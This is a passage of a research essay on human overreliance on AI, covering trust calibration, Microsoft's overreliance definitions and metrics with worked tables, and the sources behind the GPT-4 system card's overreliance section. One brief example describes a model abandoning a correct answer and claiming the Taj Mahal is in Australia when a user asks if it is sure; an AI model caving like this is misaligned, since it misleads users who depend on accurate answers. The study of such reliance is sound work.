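Later tests of this sort of advice had mixed results, and showing people a system's process was riskier than showing them its track record. Wischnewski and colleagues found that showing a system's confidence, or updating people on its reliability, often helped, though it sometimes meant extra work. Explanations of how a system had reached its answer helped in some experiments and made no difference in others. In one study, people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at spotting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

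### Warranted and unwarranted trust

People can trust a reliable machine for reasons unrelated to its reliability. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. Their example is a user who trusts a model's predictions because its interface is attractive. Well-funded products tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so this user may still get good predictions. But the user would also trust a worse model if it had the same interface.

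That suggests a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse without changing anything else.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use "warranted" and "calibrated" to mean the same thing, but by this definition trust can be one without being the other. If a user trusts an 85% accurate model at 85 because its replies are well written, that trust is calibrated but unwarranted. The user whose trust fell from 95 to 72 after the update has trust that is at least partly warranted, since it responded to the model's decline, but it is still 12 points too high. Warrant is a better guide than current calibration to whether trust will match the model's accuracy after the next update.

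Jacovi and colleagues also insist that people trust a machine *to do* something, which they call a contract. They imagine a model that is right only half the time overall but is much more accurate for some groups of people than for others. Once users know which groups, they can predict when the model will be right and rely on it then, even though the model itself has not improved. Functional specificity has much the same benefit, and both ideas imply that "Do you trust this model?" is an incomplete question.

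### Putting trust and capability on one scale

The example of the user at 85 depends on treating a trust score as a success rate, which Lee and See's definition doesn't justify. If trust is an attitude, there's no obvious fact about whether a score of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire is too much trust for a model that is right 85% of the time.

Most experiments avoid this problem rather than solve it. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method compares people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and treats higher trust in the more reliable one as a sign of calibration. People who rated their trust in a 97% accurate system at 95 out of 100 and in a 68% accurate system at 90 would pass this test, even though they greatly overtrust the second system. Correlations have a similar weakness, because trust that is 20 points too high for every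 system still correlates perfectly with capability.

Eighteen of the 96 studies instead compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some of the images to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could work out how many images a person ought to hand over, and counted anything above that as overtrust. This standard is clear, but it measures reliance rather than trust, because some participants may have handed over more images just to reduce their work.

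Another solution is to ask people how often the machine is right, because their estimates would be in the same units as its capability. But Skitka's students followed wrong instructions despite giving low estimates, so measuring belief alone would have missed the problem.

This objection is serious for anyone who wants to report a number, but less so for the concept. We can say without a scale that a lawyer who believes a tool can't invent cases trusts it too much for legal research, or that an operator who refuses to use a controller better than any human trusts it too little. Most of the practical cases that worried Lee and See involved mismatches about that large.

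### When calibrated trust is not enough

Even perfectly calibrated trust wouldn't guarantee appropriate reliance, because people weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. In Lee and Moray's experiments, operators leaned towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and towards the automatic controllers when the reverse was true. Suppose two research assistants both trust a model's citations at 68, which is correct. One rates their own research at 90 and ignores the model, while the other rates theirs at 50 and follows it. If both assistants' research actually merits 75, the second relies on the model too much because they underrate themselves, and better information about the model won't correct that.

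People's confidence in their own abilities is often inaccurate. Lee and See cite a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed just as well. In another comparison, students had more self-confidence than pilots and were less willing to hand tasks to automation, apparently because the pilots were more used to automation.

Workload and attitude to risk also affect whether people rely on a system. Wisniewski and colleagues show how a driver with an accurate view of a navigation system can still wrongly decide to follow it, because they misjudge the route they already know or fear one bad outcome more than another.

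People's reported trust can also conflict with their behavior. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids in practice. A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke is stronger evidence against the idea that calibration fixes reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in this experiment, information about an expert system helped people match their confidence to its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

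Some of the conflict may come from the experiments. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because they have nothing to lose. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, and few that recruited experts. Questionnaires might predict behaviour better when people could lose their jobs over a wrong answer.

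Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour allows for all of this, since it includes self-confidence, workload and perceived risk. The objections apply mainly to a simplified version of their account, in which people rely on machines too much because they trust them too much, so calibrating trust better would be enough to fix the problem. Researchers have not settled on a replacement. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and note that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

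### Chiou and Lee's revision

Lee later concluded that calibration was too narrow a goal. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that research on calibrated trust treats the person as a supervisor who decides whether to rely on a machine with fixed abilities. They think this view fits poorly with increasingly capable automation and with workplaces with flatter hierarchies, where people and machines work more like partners. They add that it leaves out results that depend on the whole system, such as whether the partners cooperate well and recover from surprises.

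Chiou and Lee therefore want designers to support a *process of trusting*. The machine should be responsive, meaning that it adjusts to the person and the situation and the person can influence it. They organise their account around the situation in which people decide, the signals through which person and machine convey meaning, the sequence of their interactions, and the strategies they follow. When goals conflict, being able to resolve the conflict may matter more than reliability.

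In the legal example, a responsive model might ask whether the list is for a court filing or for background reading. For a filing, the model could mark the cases it has not confirmed and offer to drop them. The assistant could reply that a short list of confirmed cases is better than a long list of likely ones. The assistant and the model would then do much of the matching of reliance to capability in conversation, instead of the assistant having to judge it alone.

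Some experiments support the idea of machines that adjust to people. Wischnewski and colleagues describe one in which a system alerted users only when they seemed to be relying on it too much or too little. Those users did better than others who constantly saw information about the system's performance. In another, a robot that estimated its partner's trust and took it into account improved the team's results. De Visser, Momen and colleagues propose the similar goal of having the person and the machine continually adapt to each other.

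These experiments still depend on calibration, however, because a system can't detect overreliance without a standard for how much reliance is right. Responsiveness could also produce a good deal of unwarranted trust, since a machine that adapts pleasantly to its user may seem more capable than it is. Chiou and Lee's account adds something useful where people and machines negotiate over goals. But when the output is a citation that either exists or doesn't, the right question is still the older one of whether the user's trust matches the machine's capability.

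## How the industry defined and measured overreliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can measure it only indirectly. AI developers have mostly defined overreliance as a behaviour instead, in which the user accepts wrong output, and experimenters can count how often this happens. The count can be high even when the AI helps its user a lot, so it matters what developers count and what they compare it with.

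### Early warnings about generated code

OpenAI's paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) lists over-reliance first among the risks of Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. Codex could suggest code that looked right but did not do what the user wanted, and the researchers thought novice programmers might be especially likely to accept it. Documentation could easily remind users of the model's limits, but the researchers said it would take experiments with different interfaces, tasks and levels of experience to find out how to keep users vigilant.

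The Codex paper also warned that "automation bias" might become harder to guard against as models improved. This is close to the main finding of the complacency research, and Mosier and Skitka developed the term for pilots. But the paper cites no study of automation bias, complacency or trust in automation. The closest reference is a paper on assessing risk by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer. The term had been in use for more than twenty years, so someone on the team could have picked it up almost anywhere.

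Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the method behind those warnings in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. At OpenAI, they listed ways Codex could cause harm and rated hazards by severity and probability, adapting a US Department of Defense standard. One hazard, which the team nicknamed "falling asleep at the wheel", was that developers would trust the model with critical output, such as documentation, and miss safety-relevant details they would have noticed working by hand.

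That description includes a comparison with unaided work, which most later definitions leave out. Skitka made this comparison by having half the students fly without an aid. Khlaaf and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and overreliance is not among the three hazards they rated as published examples.

They suggested highlighting generated code, or potential mistakes if software could find them reliably, and adding delays so that users had time to review each suggestion. Highlighting everything the model wrote would probably do little, for the same reason that the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not help Skitka's students. People already know that an error is possible, and neither cue shows them where to look.

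Khlaaf and colleagues cite 35 works, including the military standard and Leveson's book on system safety, but again no study of automation bias or trust. They drew on safety engineering, a field close to human factors. The two OpenAI documents are not independent evidence of what the industry knew, because all five people who wrote the hazard analysis had also worked on the Codex paper.

The overlap extends to DeepMind, where Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a survey of harms from language models in 2021. Khlaaf and colleagues describe it as a taxonomy with six categories of risk, and note that the code generation risks it lists derive from their own work on Codex. The three documents therefore mostly share one line of thought, at least on generated code.

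### Microsoft's 2022 review

In June 2022, Microsoft published *Overreliance on AI*, a review in which Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) drew on about 60 papers to explain how overreliance happens, what its consequences are, and how to measure and reduce it. They wrote that overreliance occurs "when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs".

This definition is much broader than Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias because it does not mention why the user accepted the output. It is also narrower in one respect, since it fits commission errors well but is awkward for omission errors, where there may be no output to accept. The word "start" suggests a change over time, as in complacency, although the usual measures only count accepted errors.

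Passi and Vorvoreanu were concerned that overreliance could harm the product as well as the user. Accepting errors causes problems that can eventually make people lose trust in the system. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, misuse can end in disuse. They also pointed out that policymakers were calling for more human oversight of AI, which makes users the final check when it fails. Overreliance weakens that check because a person who accepts whatever the AI produces is not overseeing it.

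A later Microsoft synthesis cites the review's explanation that people accept wrong outputs because they overestimate the system or underestimate themselves. Lee and Moray had found much the same balance between trust and self-confidence in their simulated plant. The explanation fits the Indiana lawyer much better than it fits the assistant with the ringing phone.

Passi and Vorvoreanu say the 60 papers they reviewed come from different research areas, and according to the later synthesis, the review covered traditional AI such as decision-support and recommender systems. Neither description shows how much of the review draws on aviation, clinical or trust research; the decision-support studies, for example, could include dozens of clinical experiments or none.

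### How Microsoft's definition changed

Microsoft later set up a research initiative on appropriate reliance, involving dozens of its researchers and practitioners. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) reviewed about 50 papers and extended the earlier account to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Industry researchers defined appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, and paired overreliance with under-reliance, in which people ignore correct outputs. The pairing matters for designers because making users suspicious of everything can reduce overreliance but also lead them to ignore correct outputs.

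Passi and colleagues also identified two assumptions that most studies make. The first is that somebody knows whether the output is correct, which fails for a draft business plan because there is no answer key for it. The second is that an output is either entirely right or entirely wrong, which fails for a list with nine real cases and one invented one, since the sensible response is to accept most of it.

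Generative AI is also hard to check. The same request can produce different answers, and a model may change a correct answer when the user questions it. In Passi and colleagues' example, a model correctly locates the Taj Mahal, but when asked whether it is sure, it apologises and says the building is in Australia. A legal assistant who asks a model to confirm one of its own citations may therefore learn very little from the reply. Checking a long answer also takes effort, and people often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

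The definition changed again when *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) turned the research into a procedure for product teams. In Microsoft's online version of the framework, overreliance happens when users accept "incorrect or incomplete AI outputs", typically because the system's design makes errors hard to spot.

The added word "incomplete" covers something like the omission errors in the cockpit experiments. The framework's own example is a product whose documents leave out information, leading a business to make a costly decision. In the legal example, the word would cover an accurate case summary that doesn't mention that a higher court has overturned the ruling. Such omissions are harder to count than false statements because someone must first decide what a complete answer would contain.

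The new definition also moves the usual cause from the user's judgement to the product's design. Moray would presumably have approved, since he objected to blaming operators for signals that a badly designed system made them miss. This emphasis is useful for people who build products, but it doesn't always fit. The fake citation to *Royer v. Nelson* was easy to expose, but nobody checked it before filing.

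Microsoft intends the framework for products that base their output on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results, which is a narrower scope than the title suggests. Microsoft asks teams to consider how often the AI makes mistakes, how easily users can detect them, what harm would follow, and which users are most at risk. The framework lists low AI literacy, lack of expertise, unfamiliarity with the task and high overall trust in AI as risk factors. Teams are also asked to imagine the news headline that would follow if users relied on the product too much.

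One note in the framework warns that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, a point familiar from the complacency experiments. But only two of the 25 research papers the framework lists appeared in ergonomics or human factors publications, and both concern *mental models*, which are people's ideas of how a system works.

The 2024 synthesis has even fewer links to the older field. Of its 50 references, 46 are from 2022 or later, and the other four concern the psychology of reasoning and judgement. It cites nothing by Lee and See, Parasuraman or Mosier. Passi and colleagues support a point about human oversight with a 2023 paper by Sellen and Horvitz that draws design lessons from aviation.

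A review of research on generative AI will cite recent papers, so its citations are weak evidence of what its authors had read. They may also have learned of older findings from the 2022 review or the papers they cite. The citations are better evidence of what readers would learn. A product manager who relied on the 2024 and 2025 documents would find very little to suggest that people had been running experiments on this problem since the 1990s.

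### Remedies that can backfire

Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, reduced Microsoft's advice to three goals. Designers should give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signal when they need to verify something, and make verification easy. Realistic expectations are roughly what Lee and See meant by calibration. The other two goals concern attention and effort, so they could help even people whose expectations are already realistic.

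The 2024 synthesis describes experiments on each kind of remedy. In one, by Goyal and colleagues, people who saw background information from outside the AI's own material still agreed with 47% of its wrong outputs, compared with 61% for people who did not see it. In another, people found 50% more mistakes in a model's summaries when they also had the model's written criticism of its own work.

Some remedies work because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld give the example of an AI that reports whether there is a path through a maze. If it answers only "yes", the user has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the path, the user can just follow the line. A link to the text of a court case similarly makes a citation easier to check, although the user still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

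Highlighting uncertain words has had mixed results. In a study of people researching cars with a language model, it more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the model was wrong. In a study of generated code, highlighting the parts that a programmer would probably need to edit helped, but highlighting the parts the model had been least likely to generate did not. Khlaaf and colleagues' suggestion of marking potential mistakes therefore looks better than their suggestion of marking generated code in general, but its usefulness depends heavily on how the software chooses what to mark.

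A model can also express doubt in words. In one experiment, replies that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance without eliminating it. They could also make people slower and less confident in the system. The larger problem is that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. A user who learns to check its answers less when it sounds certain may accept more errors than before.

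Other remedies can backfire too. Passi and colleagues report that people found explanations convincing even when they contained contradictions or fabrications. Microsoft warns that merely including sources can make people trust an answer more, which is worrying if nobody opens them. Self-criticism by the model can instead lower people's opinion of fairly good outputs. Microsoft's researchers therefore recommend testing every remedy on real users. OpenAI's Codex team had reached the same conclusion.

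### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All these experiments need a rule for deciding when reliance was a mistake. Most judge by the outcome, so a person over-relied if they accepted a wrong answer from the AI. Fok and Weld proposed judging the person's strategy instead, so that people rely appropriately when they accept the AI's answer on tasks where they should expect it to do better than they would.

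Passi and colleagues quote a case from Fok and Weld in which a person has historically been right 60% of the time on some decision and an AI has been right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure of the answer and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong this time. Their reliance is inappropriate if judged by the outcome but appropriate if judged by the strategy, because the AI was far more likely to be right.

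Over 100,000 such decisions, a person who always followed the AI would make about one mistake, and a person who always ignored it would make about 40,000. Yet by the usual measure, the first person's overreliance rate would be 100%, because they accepted the AI's only wrong answer.

The objection is a more extreme form of the one raised by the results of Skitka's students, who did better with an unreliable aid than without one. It is convincing when the only choice is between the AI's answer and the person's own, as in Fok and Weld's case, but in practice people can often check the AI's answer. If an AI makes one error in 100,000 answers, spending five minutes checking each answer takes 500,000 minutes, or about four years of full-time work, for each error. The checks are worthwhile only if missing that error would be worse than losing that time, which is true of few office tasks but clearly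 true of some medical and engineering decisions.

Judging by strategy can also be harsher than judging by outcome. Suppose the legal assistant files ten unchecked citations from a model that invents one case in ten, and by luck all ten are real. By the outcome standard, the assistant did nothing wrong, because every accepted output was correct. Filing them unchecked was still a bad strategy, because an assistant who looked the cases up would almost never file an invented one.

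Passi and colleagues conclude that the outcome standard is ineffective for generative AI and that the strategy standard may suit it better. This conclusion is too strong, because their objection that somebody has to know which outputs are correct also applies to the strategy standard. To know how well the AI can be expected to perform, a user needs to know which of its past outputs were correct. An average may not be enough, since a sensible strategy for a model's summaries may be a poor one for its citations.

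The same synthesis then recommends measuring outcomes, by counting the right answers people accept and the wrong ones they reject. This is understandable, because experimenters can record an outcome from a single answer, while a person's strategy depends on what they had reason to expect, which is much harder to record.

### What a 60% overreliance rate means

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. (The figures are invented.)

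| AI's answer | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%.

An overreliance rate of 60% is realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them.

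If the user replaces each of the eight rejected wrong answers with a right one, and each of the four rejected right answers with a wrong one, the user and the AI together get 76 + 8 = 84 answers right, while the AI alone would have got 80. A high overreliance rate therefore does not by itself show that the AI does harm, or even that the person adds nothing.

The table is also a counterexample to a broader claim in the synthesis, that both overreliance and under-reliance make a person and an AI perform worse together than either would alone. That can happen, and Passi and colleagues cite a field experiment with professional workers as evidence, but the definitions don't imply it.

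Reducing overreliance can even lower the score. A more suspicious user might accept only 6 of the 20 wrong answers, but also only 65 of the 80 right ones. The overreliance rate has halved to 30%, and a company that reported only that rate would count this as a success. On the same assumptions, however, the score is 65 + 14 = 79, five points lower than before and one point lower than the AI's score alone.

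The benefit also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the user in the table rejects 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones whatever the AI's accuracy, then:

user's contribution = 40% × share of answers that are wrong − 5% × share that are right

A user who accepts 60% of the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) and rejects 5% of its right ones (under-reliance) improves the score as long as the AI is right less than about 89% of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same user would correct 0.8 answers in 100 and spoil 4.9, lowering the score from 98 to 93.9. As models improve, a low rate of under-reliance can therefore lead to more wrong answers than a high rate of overreliance.

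These scores count all errors equally, though errors often differ in seriousness. If the 12 accepted errors were invented court cases, which people rarely produce when researching by hand, the AI might do more harm than good even with a total of 84. The calculation also assumes that the user fixes every error they reject. If they fixed only three of the eight, the total would be 79.

A score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people a little more willing to follow it, such as a more confident tone, can raise their score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of trials with appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell right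 advice from wrong.

Researchers also calculate overreliance in different ways. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists two ratios that they have used. One divides the number of times people follow wrong advice by the number of times they don't, which for the user in the table is 12/8, or 1.5. The other seems to be the share of all advice, right or wrong, that people follow, which would be 88% for the same user. Overreliance scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

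### Starting from the user's first answer

The table compares the user and the AI together to the AI alone. To find out whether the AI helps or harms the user, a researcher also needs to know how the user would have done without it. Max Schemmer and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a measure called *appropriateness of reliance*, which uses the same before-and-after design as the clinical studies of harmful switches.

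The measure has two parts, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

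A person who always made the best use of the AI would score 100% on both. The measure ignores cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start, because the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

The invented user's first answers might have looked like this:

| User's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | User ends with AI's answer | Right at the end |
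|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 88 | 84 |

The user accepts the same 76 right answers and 12 wrong ones from the AI as before. Relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 8 out of 10, also 80%. The user would have got 70 answers right alone and gets 84 right with the AI, because the user corrects 16 wrong answers with its help and changes only two right answers to wrong ones. The other ten of the 12 wrong answers behind the 60% overreliance rate were on questions that the user had already got wrong.

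The overreliance rate does not take the user's first answers into account. If the user had been right at first on all 20 questions that the AI got wrong, the rate would still be 60%, but the result would be much worse, because the AI would have turned 12 right answers into wrong ones.

Microsoft's 2024 version of the measure loses part of this advantage. Passi and colleagues attribute their version to Schemmer and colleagues, but they measure correct AI reliance as the percentage of all correct outputs that the user agrees with, including those where the user was already right. They measure correct self-reliance as the percentage of all incorrect outputs that the user disagrees with. The user in the table scores 80% on both parts of the original measure, and so is equally good at taking right advice and resisting wrong advice. On Microsoft's version, the same user scores 95% and 40%, and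 so looks very good at taking right advice but poor at resisting wrong advice.

Microsoft's version has the practical advantage of working without a first answer. But its measures are then just the overreliance and under-reliance rates subtracted from 100%. Passi and colleagues themselves regard perfect scores as hard to achieve, and suggest that it is more practical to ask whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. The invented user and the AI pass that test, scoring 84 together against 70 and 80 separately.

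The two parts of Schemmer's measure are worth keeping separate, because a remedy can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. When the explanations included examples, relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations that only listed the features the AI had used, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. These wide ranges leave the sizes of the effects very uncertain, but their directions suggest that examples made people more willing to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

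The terms are not settled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes three competing vocabularies for the same events. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, the traditional term is "appropriate reliance", Schemmer's is "correct AI reliance", and the third vocabulary's is "beneficial over-reliance". The last term would be contradictory in Microsoft's usage.

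Asking for a first answer also suits some uses of AI much better than others, because people often turn to a language model when they have no answer of their own. The legal assistant who requests ten cases has no first list for the researcher to compare with the model's. Making the assistant compile one would remove most of the reason for using the model, and after a day of reading case law, the assistant would probably read the model's list much more critically.

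## Where the GPT-4 system card's account of overreliance came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* came out in March 2023, nine months after Microsoft's review. It describes in a few paragraphs how people come to trust a language model too much, but it gives no overreliance rates and reports no experiment comparing people's answers with and without the model. Much of the description matches what researchers had written about pilots, clinicians and plant operators, in some cases 40 years earlier. This match doesn't show where OpenAI got the ideas, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would.

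### A standard for judging influence

A claim from older research can turn up in a new document in at least four ways, and each leaves different evidence:

- *Citing the original studies.* The document names a study beside a claim that the study supports. Details that only a reader of the study would know, such as its numbers or conditions, strengthen the case.
- *Citing them through a review.* The document names a review, and its claims follow what the review contains.
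- *Restating a conclusion without a source.* The document names nothing, but there is separate evidence that its writers had met the research, such as a distinctive term or an earlier paper of theirs that cites it.
- *Reaching the conclusion independently.* The writers had observations of their own that could have led them to it.

Lawyers use precedents in all these ways. Even a direct citation to a case can mislead. If it repeats a textbook's misprint of the year, the lawyer probably read only the textbook. When a brief states a rule without a citation, the lawyer may have learned the rule at law school or worked it out independently, and a reader can't tell which from the brief alone.

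To tell whether the writers restated an idea or discovered it independently, one has to check what they had already read or published and what they could have seen for themselves. Each claim needs a separate check, because a single paragraph can mix borrowed ideas with new ones.

### What OpenAI wrote

Overreliance is the last of twelve risks listed in the GPT-4 system card, after hallucinations, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and others. OpenAI did not intend the list as a ranking. The section on overreliance is a little under 500 words long.

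The system card's account of overreliance begins with the model's mistakes. GPT-4 still made up facts and sometimes stuck to them, and it did so more convincingly than earlier models. One reason OpenAI gives is that false information could appear among accurate, detailed information. For example, a list might contain nine real cases and one invented one.

OpenAI says overreliance occurs when users "excessively trust and depend on the model", which can lead to unnoticed mistakes and poor oversight. Users may stop watching for errors because they trust the model, fail to supervise it as closely as the situation requires, or use it in fields they don't know well. They may also lose skills or never develop them. OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more capable and more widely used.

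OpenAI cites Microsoft's review a few lines later but defines overreliance differently. The review, by Passi and Vorvoreanu, defined it purely as a behaviour, whereas OpenAI's definition combines a behaviour (dependence) with an attitude (trust), which Lee and See had kept separate. The word "excessively" also requires a standard for how much trust would be right, and the card doesn't give one. OpenAI's definition leaves unclear whether an assistant who distrusts the model but pastes in its list before a deadline has over-relied on it.

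Earlier, in the card's section on hallucinations, OpenAI writes that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust a model that gives them correct information on subjects they know. For example, a tax lawyer who finds that every tax case the model cites is real might then accept the employment cases it cites without checking them. OpenAI has edited the stand-alone card since its release (it now mentions DALL-E 3, a later image generator), but the claim has the same wording in the copy of the card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

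### The reference list

None of the card's 105 references is a study of automation in aviation, of computer advice in medicine, or of trust in automation. Mosier, Skitka, Parasuraman, Bainbridge, Goddard, and Lee and See are absent. Two titles contain the word "automation", but one belongs to a report on disinformation and the other to an economics paper on demographics.

The only reference in the overreliance section is to Passi and Vorvoreanu. It follows the sentence in which OpenAI says that users are less likely to challenge or verify a model's answers as its mistakes become harder to detect and trust in it grows.

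OpenAI cited old sources on other subjects, including a 1988 paper on a notation for chemical structures and a 1992 guide to the internet. It also sometimes cited many sources at once, with eight in one sentence about language models and stereotypes.

The GPT-4 system card shows no sign of drawing directly on the original studies. It cites none of them and contains no numbers or experimental conditions that could only have come from reading one.

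### Seven claims and their earlier matches

The table sets OpenAI's main claims about overreliance beside early research that made a similar point. Still older matches may exist.

| OpenAI's claim | Early match | Microsoft's 2022 review | Source OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust lowers vigilance, so users verify less | Complacency experiments, 1993 | Yes, in broad terms | The Microsoft review |
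| Non-experts find it hard to spot mistakes | Bainbridge, 1983 (in part); Goddard's review, 2012 (in part) | Not in its abstract | None |
| Users may lose skills or fail to develop them | Bainbridge, 1983 | Not in its abstract | None |
| The risk grows with capability | Bainbridge, 1983 (in part); OpenAI's Codex paper, 2021 | Not in its abstract | None |
| Hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful | Parasuraman and Riley, 1997 (in part) | Not in its abstract | None |
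| Hedging may itself build trust | Meyer, 2001 (in part) | Not in its abstract | Its own unpublished "early studies" |
| Users may stop noticing caveats | Alarm research that Lee and See reviewed, 2004 | Not in its abstract | None |

OpenAI cites a published source, a review, for one of its seven claims. The review seems to support that claim. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on the advice language models give, summarises the review as showing that users tend to adopt AI advice without adequately checking it.

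The third column is weak evidence about the other six. An abstract of a few sentences leaves out most of what a review of about 60 papers contains, so the review may well support more of the card than the abstract suggests. Expertise is a likely example, because Passi and Vorvoreanu list lack of expertise as a risk factor in Microsoft's later framework. Even if the review supports every claim, a reader of the card couldn't know that, because the citation is attached to only one sentence.

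The claim about skills matches Bainbridge's almost exactly, because OpenAI mentions both of her worries, lost skills and skills never acquired, in one sentence. But people have said the same about pocket calculators, so even an exact match wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had read *Ironies of Automation*.

The claim about truthfulness, which OpenAI calls counterintuitive, would not have surprised a complacency researcher. PSQH's patient-safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports a 2007 study that found people are less likely to question automation they perceive as right at least 70% of the time. The article also attributes to Parasuraman and Manzey the view that complacency depends on a person's experience with the particular technology. OpenAI makes much the same argument, and adds that experience with a model in a familiar subject can mislead people in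 an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI writes that hallucinations "can" become more dangerous as models improve, which is careful enough, but it doesn't mention that this happens only if people's checking falls by enough to outweigh the improvement.

### An earlier OpenAI paper that cited the clinical research

The best evidence that OpenAI knew of the older research is its own paper *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited sources in its answers. The researchers noted that it made false statements less often than GPT-3 but that its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. They wrote that this, together with the "well-documented problem" of automation bias, could lead to overreliance. They cited the 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt on automation bias.

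That was in December 2021, six months before Microsoft's review and 15 months before the GPT-4 card. The argument is also very close to the card's. In both, a new model makes fewer errors than its predecessor but presents the remaining ones more convincingly, and OpenAI worries that people will accept them.

So some people at OpenAI had already connected overreliance with research on clinicians, and had a suitable citation for it. OpenAI thanks Jacob Hilton, one of the four people who led the WebGPT project, for comments on drafts of the card. The card also cites the blog post that announced WebGPT, but only in the introduction, where it mentions web browsing as one use of language models.

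This does not show that whoever wrote the overreliance section knew of the reference to Goddard's review. Hilton may have commented on other parts of the card, or assumed that a short section didn't need another reference. An individual writer could still have worked out independently in 2023 that authoritative answers lead to overreliance, but OpenAI as a company can hardly have done so, because it had published the idea with a clinical citation in 2021.

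The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is a weaker link because it used the term "automation bias" without a source, and by then the term was no longer confined to specialists. Axios' *In AI we trust* (2019), a short news item, explained automation bias to general readers, mentioned that the early studies were about autopilots, and warned that the problem could get much worse as the technology became more complex. Someone who had read only that article could have written several sentences of OpenAI's account.

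### Other possible routes

The card's acknowledgements and list of testers suggest other ways the older ideas could have reached OpenAI, but neither is strong evidence that they did so.

Microsoft's safety teams may have recommended the company's own review to OpenAI, which thanks them for their partnership on safe deployment. But the thanks concern deployment in general, and the review was public, so OpenAI could have found it independently. A recommendation from Microsoft would help explain why OpenAI cited this review and not Goddard's, but it wouldn't show whether anyone at OpenAI looked up the studies the review cites.

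OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts to test the model. Most came from 13 fields that it names, which include human-computer interaction, healthcare and law but not human factors or aviation. A specialist in human-computer interaction could easily have known about trust in automation, and someone in healthcare could have known about ignored alerts. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that were already prominent among academics and AI companies.

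One of the named testers is Lauren Kahn, later the lead author of the Georgetown brief on automation bias. Kahn and colleagues explain omission and commission errors, discuss how Airbus and Boeing designed their cockpits, and compare how the US Army and Navy supervised automated missile systems. The card lacks this kind of knowledge. But the brief came out in November 2024, 20 months after the card, so it is poor evidence of what Kahn knew or told OpenAI in 2022. Whether or not Kahn raised the distinction between omissions and commissions, the published card doesn't include it.

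The evidence of influence from safety engineering is better. OpenAI thanks Heidy Khlaaf for comments on drafts, and it cites the hazard analysis by Khlaaf and colleagues to explain how it chose the areas for the experts to test. This counts as a direct citation by the standard above. But that analysis cites no research on automation bias or trust, so the system card can't have got those findings from it.

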